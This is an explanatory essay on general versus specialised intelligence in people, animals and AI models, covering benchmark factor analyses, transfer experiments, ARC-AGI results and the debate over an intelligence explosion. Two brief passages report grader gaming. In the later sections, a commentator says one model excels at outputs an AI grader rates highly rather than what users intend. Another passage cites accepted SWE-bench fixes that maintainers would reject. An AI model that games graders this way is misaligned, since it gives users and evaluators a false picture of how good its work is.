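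Process overlap theory, by Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is similar to Thomson's earlier idea. Thomson thought that tests sample all processes equally, but according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Kovacs and Conway think that tests draw on some general processes, such as those that control attention, more often than on specialised ones. Someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly at both word problems and spatial puzzles, even if the verbal and spatial processes are separate. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between g and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. This correlation is consistent with both process overlap theory and a single general ability that depends heavily on working memory.

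These explanations differ on what happens when one process improves. If a single mechanism causes g, improving it should raise performance on every test. In Thomson's model, improving one process helps only with the tests that use it. In the mutualism model, a gain in one ability can spread to the others, but only as they develop. Correlations between test scores can't show which explanation is right, because all three can produce the same correlations.

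The scores also can't be used to study abilities that everyone has to the same degree. If everyone could control their attention equally well, attention might be essential to every test and still contribute nothing to g.

### The case for specialised mechanisms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception relies on modules. A module in his sense works quickly and automatically, handles one kind of information, and has little access to the rest of what a person knows. Optical illusions are the standard example, because two lines can still look unequal after we measure them and find they are the same length.

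Fodor didn't think that general reasoning worked this way, but the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that evolution has produced specialised mechanisms for reasoning too. When a species faces the same problem for many generations, natural selection can favour a quick, reliable solution. A completely general problem-solver would have too many possibilities to consider. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are already 10 billion possible sequences.

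Burkart and colleagues accept that a general ability needs something to narrow the search, but argue that this doesn't have to be a complete module. Animals readily learn to associate a taste, but not a sound, with later nausea. Young animals also pay attention to whatever their mothers are handling. Such biases limit which things an animal learns about, but don't determine what it learns about them.

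The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right.

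People do much better when the cards represent four drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Cosmides found in 1989 that about three-quarters of people also succeeded with an invented rule about which members of a tribe may eat a prized food. She concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting those who cheat by taking a benefit without meeting its conditions.

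The main criticism, which Fodor himself made, is that the two versions of the puzzle are different tasks. In the drinking version, people take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. In the letter version, they have to find out whether the rule is true. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) also got high success rates with rules unrelated to cheating, by making it easy to think of a case that would break the rule and giving people a reason to look for one. A later study of a patient with brain damage is harder for the critics to explain, although it involved only one person. Both of his tasks involved looking for violations, but he was much worse at finding people who broke rules of social exchange than people who broke safety rules. The puzzle shows clearly that reasoning depends on content, but it is much weaker evidence for an evolved cheat detector.

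It is also hard to recognise an evolved module by how it works. Burkart and colleagues point out that skills such as solving equations or playing chess become fast and automatic with practice, and call these learned skills "secondary modules". An adult's mind could therefore contain many specialised skills acquired through a general learning ability.

### Whether practice carries over to other tasks

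Ruben Arslan and colleagues point out in a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' article that if a core ability causes g, training that ability should improve performance on very different tasks. Psychologists call this kind of improvement far transfer, and improvement on closely related tasks near transfer.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student, S.F., who practised repeating random digits for more than 230 hours and increased the number he could remember from 7 to 79. S.F. was a long-distance runner and learned to group the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for a mile. He also did as well on other digit tests as memory experts with a lifetime of training. But he still remembered only about seven letters, which he couldn't turn into running times.

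S.F. had learned a method for remembering digits but hadn't enlarged his short-term memory in general. Chase and Ericsson describe similar feats in other experts, including telegraph operators who could write down Morse code while lagging 15 to 20 words behind the signal. Each expert's exceptional memory was for material from their own field.

Chess gives a cleaner test because an experimenter can use the same pieces but remove the familiar patterns. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master could put back about 16 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Fernand Gobet and Simon later combined the results of many such experiments and found that strong players have a small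 advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Most of the master's advantage depends on knowing chess positions.

These studies trained or tested particular skills, so they don't rule out far transfer from training designed to produce it. Many programmes train working memory because it correlates strongly with g. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with control groups that had also done some activity. Giving the control group an activity matters because people may do better simply by expecting training to help.

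Even transfer between memory tasks has limits. In *Working memory training involves learning new skills*, Gathercole, Dunning and colleagues found substantial transfer when the trained and untrained tasks had the same format, such as repeating a list backwards. Their explanation is that people learn a new routine, which they can reuse when another task requires it.

Burkart and colleagues think that some working memory training does raise general intelligence. Arslan and colleagues reply that the existing studies can't establish this. Most training programmes are short compared with years of schooling, so the results don't show that general abilities are fixed, but they are evidence against the idea that practising one mental task for a few weeks will improve thinking in general.

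### General intelligence in other animals

We wouldn't expect to find g in mice if it depended on language or schooling. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that gave animals several learning tasks and looked for a general factor. In one, 56 mice learned to avoid danger, tell odours apart and find their way through mazes, among other things. A general factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance, and most of the other mouse studies found between 30 and 40 per cent. But a study of 60 mice with a different set of tasks found no general factor.

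One study found that the general factor (g) in mice wasn't explained by differences in calmness or activity, which might help a mouse do better at everything without making it more intelligent. In another study, mice with higher g were better at working out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by elimination. Working memory training raised g in a study of 29 mice, mainly by improving their ability to ignore distractions. That is closer to far transfer than most results in people, although the sample was small.

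The evidence from apes is mixed. One study found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, but an earlier one with a similar set of tasks found none in 106 chimpanzees or in 105 young children. Since the factor is well established in people, its absence in the children may mean that the tasks were unsuitable for detecting it.

Other studies compare whole species. An analysis of 24 groups of primates found that a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of their rankings on nine kinds of task. Great apes ranked highest, and the factor correlates with brain size. Burkart and colleagues argue that if each species had only its own collection of modules, we wouldn't expect the same species to do well at everything. They conclude that the minds of people and other vertebrates combine evolved modules with skills learned through general intelligence.

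Several commentators accept the correlations but not this interpretation. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that harmful mutations tend to damage several abilities at once. Individuals with more of these mutations would do worse on many tests, so scores would correlate even if every ability had its own mechanism. Larger or better-connected brains could likewise improve many separate abilities, which would explain why some species do better than others. Arslan and colleagues add that intelligence in people also correlates with health and height, as we would expect if mutations affect the whole body.

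Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that many animal tests measure only how fast an animal learns that a cue leads to a reward. A mouse that learns this quickly will do well on tests of both colour and location, but they wouldn't call that intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues make the broadest objection in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017). They argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so a pattern in test scores doesn't justify conclusions about how minds work or evolved.

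These objections weaken the case that animals have a single general mechanism, but they don't explain the mouse training result, since training doesn't remove mutations. A direct test would be to teach animals a solution in one domain and see whether those with higher g were better at applying it in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend this test and report that nobody had yet done it with rodents or primates. Irene Pepperberg's commentary describes such transfer in a parrot that had learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common or no difference between them. Without further training, it used the word when two objects were the same size, and later when no group in a collection had the number of objects she asked about. This is good evidence of flexibility in one bird, but it doesn't connect flexibility with a general factor.

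### General differences and specific skills

The psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory explains how people can differ in general ability while their skills remain specific. Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, acquired knowledge and skills. People use fluid intelligence to build crystallised intelligence. Burkart and colleagues say that the theory has considerable empirical support.

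Suppose Anna needs 100 hours of practice to reach a certain standard in French, algebra or chess, and Ben needs 200 hours for each. If both spend the same amount of time on each subject, Anna will be ahead in all three. Test scores from many people who differ in this way would show a strong general factor, even if practising chess did nothing to improve their French.

Some skills do help widely, because other subjects use them directly. Almost every school subject involves reading, and physics involves algebra. When two skills have little in common, even a fast learner has to practise each of them. Anna would need 1,000 hours to learn ten such skills, which is half as long as Ben would need but ten times as long as she would need for one.

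## Evidence on general and specific abilities in AI systems

Researchers have studied AI models in the same two ways they have studied people. Some compare many models' scores on many tests to look for a general factor, while others train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on other tasks changes.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), an early factor analysis, found three factors rather than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Finding three factors doesn't rule out a more general one, which could be causing these correlations.

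Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models and found a strong general factor across tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Three later analyses also found one: Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

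| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, the largest with 33% of the variance that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor with 66% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | first component with about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor with 75% |
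| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component with 90% |

Epoch AI and Krakauer used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of test scores with the most variance. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

The results also depend on which tests a study includes. Burnell and colleagues used several tasks that directly measure how well a model predicts text, and these tasks formed a separate factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the two early studies partly to incomplete sets of tests. Psychologists needed decades to develop tests that cover most of human intelligence, and testing AI models may require different ones.

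The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. The higher figures for AI don't mean that models are more general than people, because a sample with a wider range of ability tends to show a stronger general factor. Krakauer's 19 models ranged from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2024 and after. A sample of people that mixed small children with university students would also show a very strong general factor.

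### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method uses this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and a = 3, the formula gives scores of 23 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for GPT-5.

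The formula fits well for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, accounting for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average, although Ho and colleagues fitted it to these same scores. Capability also closely tracks METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate.

Ho and colleagues don't believe one number captures what a model can do. They used one for simplicity, and the errors in its predictions show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

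### Scores can rise together without a shared ability

If we gave children aged 5 to 15 a vocabulary test and a long-jump test, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children know more words and jump farther. But practising the long jump wouldn't improve anyone's vocabulary. Similarly, newer AI models are usually trained with more text, more compute and more practice at every kind of task customers want, so their scores can rise on all benchmarks at once even if developers have to work on each ability separately.

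This effect could be large enough to explain the correlations. Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date, and nothing else connects them. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Epoch AI found a lower median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

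Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Model size has a similar effect. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

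Krakauer adds that models learn from much of the same internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any common mechanism. Developers also work to raise their models' scores on the benchmarks they know people watch.

Comparing only models from the same period should reduce the effect of age. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
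|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| from September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets the fall after early 2024 as growing specialisation, because developers had begun to train models for long chains of reasoning. But four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. With four, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, so the differences between them were small and chance would have had more influence on the rankings.

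Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world after removing the general component. The next largest component had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as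 a side effect.

This component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. The errors Ho and colleagues found support the same conclusion, but both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores, so they aren't independent. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to spend this money if general training were enough, though even a model that generalises well might benefit from some specialised data.

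In a contingent world, AI could still become broadly capable, but a developer would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Progress across many fields would then continue only as long as the funding lasted.

### Whether training in one domain helps in others

Training experiments can show whether AI abilities are general or specific better than correlations can, because researchers choose what to train the model on. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) reports such an experiment. It first tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains hadn't carried over to other domains.

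Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using different methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, often made the copies worse at other tasks. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other domains. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it damaged existing abilities.

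The subject was the same in both cases, so the failures among the 20 models don't prove that mathematical ability is isolated from other abilities. Some of those models may have failed to transfer because of how developers trained them.

Cheng and colleagues examined more domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved easily in mathematics, code and science when they trained on problems from other domains, but in logic, simulation and tables they needed training in the domain itself to make meaningful gains.

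Cheng and colleagues connect this difference to the pretraining text, which contains plenty of mathematics, code and science but much less material from the other three domains. If they are right, reinforcement learning in one domain improves performance in another partly by helping the model use what it already knows. A model can't benefit in this way where it knows little, so a developer would still need data and trials in domains that the pretraining text hardly covers.

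Both experiments used models that were small by 2026 standards, and the problems in every domain had answers that a computer could check. We can't tell from these experiments whether training on such problems improves negotiation or the choice of research questions, where a computer can't easily check success.

### Strong at proofs, weaker at judgement

The most impressive recent results are in mathematics, where checking is most reliable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* (November 2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

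The same newsletter describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz similarly finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. He adds that the model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

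These are one commentator's impressions, though he says most of the feedback on the model has also been negative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding professional tasks. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for the contrast. A computer can easily check a proof thousands of times, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems. Nobody has a comparable check for a good essay or a correct guess about what a user meant. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed a similar division between engineering and open-ended research.

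AI models can show a strong general factor even when their abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 12 and 14 in writing. The scores correlate perfectly, although all three models write badly and the gains in writing are tiny compared with those in mathematics. A correlation shows whether the same models do best on both tests, but not how good they are or how much they have improved on each.

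### ARC-AGI and learning on new tasks

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how he defines intelligence. In the first two versions, each task gives two to six examples of a small coloured grid and its transformed version. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising answers to old tasks doesn't help.

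Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent. The contest limits the resources teams can use, and commercial models scored higher. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, recorded scores of 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model, at $2.20 a task, and 54 per cent for a system built around another model, at $30 a task. A year later, four contest teams scored above 85 per cent, and the winner reached 91.25 per cent.

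A model can score well on ARC-AGI 1, a set of grid puzzles, without broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data and can only solve puzzles of this kind. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI 1 tasks, with a little over four hours of training and testing on one H100 chip.

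The same approach solved only about 17 per cent of tasks in ARC-AGI-2, even though the format is the same. A narrow system can therefore do well on a test of general learning if its designers know the format, but it may quickly reach its limits on harder tasks. Another model of similar size later scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. A system receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's revised calculations put the best AI score at launch at 0.50 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an analysis of 160 games played by the later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found that both still scored below 1 per cent.

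ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. This harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the second harness to OpenAI and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

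Scores have risen further since then. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results as of December:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The difference between harnesses complicates the comparison with March. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Some of the early failures therefore came from models forgetting what they had learned.

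Memory alone can't explain the progress since March, because scores on the standard harness also rose greatly. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. On the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort, for about $48,000, and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, for about $26,000. The maximum setting cost less because Astra finished games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls to the model. In these games, more reasoning could therefore replace some of the trial and error.

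### Generality or targeted training

ARC Prize says it keeps the games for its official scores hidden, so a model can't have memorised them. But developers can still train on similar games, because the format and a set of demonstration games have been public since March. OpenAI and Anthropic could have created thousands of comparable games for reinforcement learning, and outsiders don't know whether they did. The rise in scores from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months could therefore reflect better general ability or training on similar games.

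The way systems solve the games gives some evidence of transfer, since coding skills evidently help with games that look nothing like ordinary programming. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other systems that write a working model of the game as a program and then plan with it. One of them scored 99 per cent on the public games in July for $400. A small open language model that won a mid-contest prize in June also played by writing and running code.

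This strategy works well because the games have fixed rules, which a system can write down exactly and test immediately. It would be much less useful for a medical problem, where a treatment may affect patients differently and take months to show its effects. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar warning from ARC Prize's organisers that doing well in closed, predictable games doesn't prove general intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested at Astra's launch that people might later see it as the first AGI.

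Models have also scored low when each new version was released. Leading models had already made good progress on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, yet almost none of that success carried over immediately. People solved both versions without months of preparation for the new format. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the standard harness restricted their memory. However, GPT-6 Astra still does far better under that restriction than the models available in March, even though the restriction lowers its score by more than a third.

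Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from the first few days will be better evidence of general learning ability than scores six months later, because developers will not yet have been able to train on the new format. If models that excel at ARC-AGI-3 start near zero again, that would suggest much of their progress was specific to ARC-AGI-3's games.

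## Whether gains in AI research would carry over to other fields

An AI company could automate its own research and still have systems that know little about developing drugs or running a factory. Their improvement in other fields would depend on how much of the gains in AI research carried over. The less carried over, the more trial and error the systems would need in each field.

### The cost of learning many fields

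Suppose there are D fields, and that reaching a given standard in any one of them from scratch takes trials costing C. Once a system has mastered the first field, a fraction t of the cost of each other field disappears. The total cost is then:

total = C + (D − 1) × (1 − t) × C

For 20 fields, the total is 20C if nothing transfers (t = 0), 10.5C if t is 0.5 and 2.9C if t is 0.9. The total keeps growing with the number of fields even when transfer is high. For 200 fields at t = 0.9, the total is 20.9C.

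Faster learning can save as much as transfer between fields. If a new learning method cut the cost of every field to a tenth, 20 fields would cost only 2C, even with no transfer. The evidence on people looks more like this case, since some people learn most things faster than others, but practice in one skill rarely improves an unrelated one. So evidence that skills don't transfer doesn't show that learning many fields would be expensive for a machine.

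The formula unrealistically treats all fields as equally expensive. Suppose trials cost 1 unit in AI research and 1,000 in medicine. With 90 per cent transfer, medicine would still cost 100 units. Transfer is also uneven. Cheng and colleagues found that training in other domains helped AI models much more in mathematics, code and science than in logic or tables.

The formula adds up costs but does not measure time. A company with enough money can work on 20 fields at once, so the total time depends on the slowest field.

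### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A system that knew nothing about medicine could therefore keep improving AI. This is a good reply to critics who think an intelligence explosion requires general intelligence, but it also means AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy speeding up.

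Let E be the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency growth accelerates by itself if E is above 1, which is the core-loop condition in another form. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition is:

E + s > 1

The extra term, s, measures how the gain in broad capabilities from each 1 per cent rise in efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If the gain shrinks, s is negative. Cunningham and colleagues call s a "superelasticity" because it is the elasticity of another elasticity.

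Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate has risen by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, but the gain in broad capabilities from each 1 per cent increase in efficiency has halved (10^−0.3 is about 0.5). Broad capabilities therefore grow at about 0.79 times their original rate (1.58 × 0.5), a slowdown of about a fifth, even though AI research has sped up by more than half.

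Cunningham and colleagues think s could be negative if scaling up existing methods is enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, because too little data is available for it. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Their best guess for AI capabilities as a whole is that the equivalent term is close to zero, since ECI scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. However, the ECI is based on benchmarks, which favour tasks with easily checked answers, so it may not show a slowdown in broad capabilities.

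The two kinds of capability are harder to separate in practice. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect a narrow acceleration to include mathematics, games and most programming, where success is easy to check. It might also bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields progress slowly.

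### Growth spurts

A growth spurt in AI research ends when the part of the work that AI systems can't improve becomes the limit. If training a model takes two processes and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so A is 1, and AI systems improve only A₂:

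| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |

A 10-fold improvement in A₂ brings most of the possible gain. After that, overall progress almost stops, even if the AI systems keep improving A₂ just as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may be poor at finding major breakthroughs, such as methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. Those are the breakthroughs that would help other fields most, so a period of rapid progress in AI research could end before other fields gained much from it.

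### Many small improvements or one general method

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson accepts that AI could make the economy grow faster, but he doubts what he calls a "local" explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big improvement in the design of its AI (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

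Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

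His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He has applied the same idea to intelligence, arguing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that even an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated environments.

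Yudkowsky answered that past growth is a poor guide because the thing doing the improving stayed roughly the same. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved knowledge and tools, but people never used those tools to redesign the brain. Engelbart's team, for example, had the same brains after building its tools as before. An AI that rewrites its own thinking methods would be improving the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky also noted that human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, which he took as only a light suggestion that a few design changes can produce a large and general gain in ability.

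He expected a self-improving system either to stall or to improve explosively, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. EURISKO, an early program that modified its own problem-solving rules, made a few improvements and then stalled.

That leaves out many possibilities between the two. In the earlier example with a return to research of 0.7, software progress keeps slowing but still brings a 30-fold improvement in under a year. Progress could also speed up and stall repeatedly if AI systems improve different parts of the work at different times. Hanson's comparison also has a weakness, because Engelbart's tools helped people work but couldn't think of improvements, while AI agents already find some.

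The debate resumed in 2017, after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program used nothing people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. In about two years, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger, without any self-improvement. He took this as evidence that a good basic design matters more than accumulated knowledge of a field. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting or linear regression. Such tools can be superhuman at particular tasks, but in his view a system as broad as the world economy would need complex combinations of many of them.

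Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can play against itself. He suggested that Hanson might now argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. This is close to the trial-cost argument. Go can't serve as a test of that argument because its trials take so little time and money.

Large language models partly support both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. One training method now produces systems that can write code, translate and answer medical questions, as we would expect on Yudkowsky's view. But companies also pay for training material for one kind of work after another, which looks more like the many separate improvements Hanson describes.

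### Practice that a data centre can't provide

Tom Reed argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce a system that is superhuman in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reasons as follows:

1. AI systems become good at the things they practise.
2. For most tasks, companies don't have the data that a system would need for practice.
3. A more efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist.
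4. Simulations can't replace the missing data.
5. So the data have to come from using AI systems throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The second step relies on a difference between doing a task and writing about it. Programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains advice and commentary but no full record of how people did it. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which a language model can write persuasive advice about without being able to play well. He compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

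The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that improved itself inside a data centre could likewise raise its test scores without becoming more useful outside it. Reed also suggests, more speculatively, that what people want from a product often becomes clear only when they choose whether to buy it, so even a perfect simulator would lack that information until the product was on sale.

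Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He also accepts that an AI company could collect the data itself, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. But that would take time and a great deal of money.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from how people learn at work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they pick up hundreds of such skills on the job.

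Patel thinks current AI systems largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. A system can write notes for its next session, but he doubts this is enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave written notes for the next. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

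Patel also infers that AI companies don't expect to solve this problem soon, because they pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel reasons that such training would be pointless if models could soon learn these things for themselves. This is weak evidence, because a company may want to sell a useful product in the meantime and, as Patel accepts, even a fast learner would benefit from already knowing the common tools.

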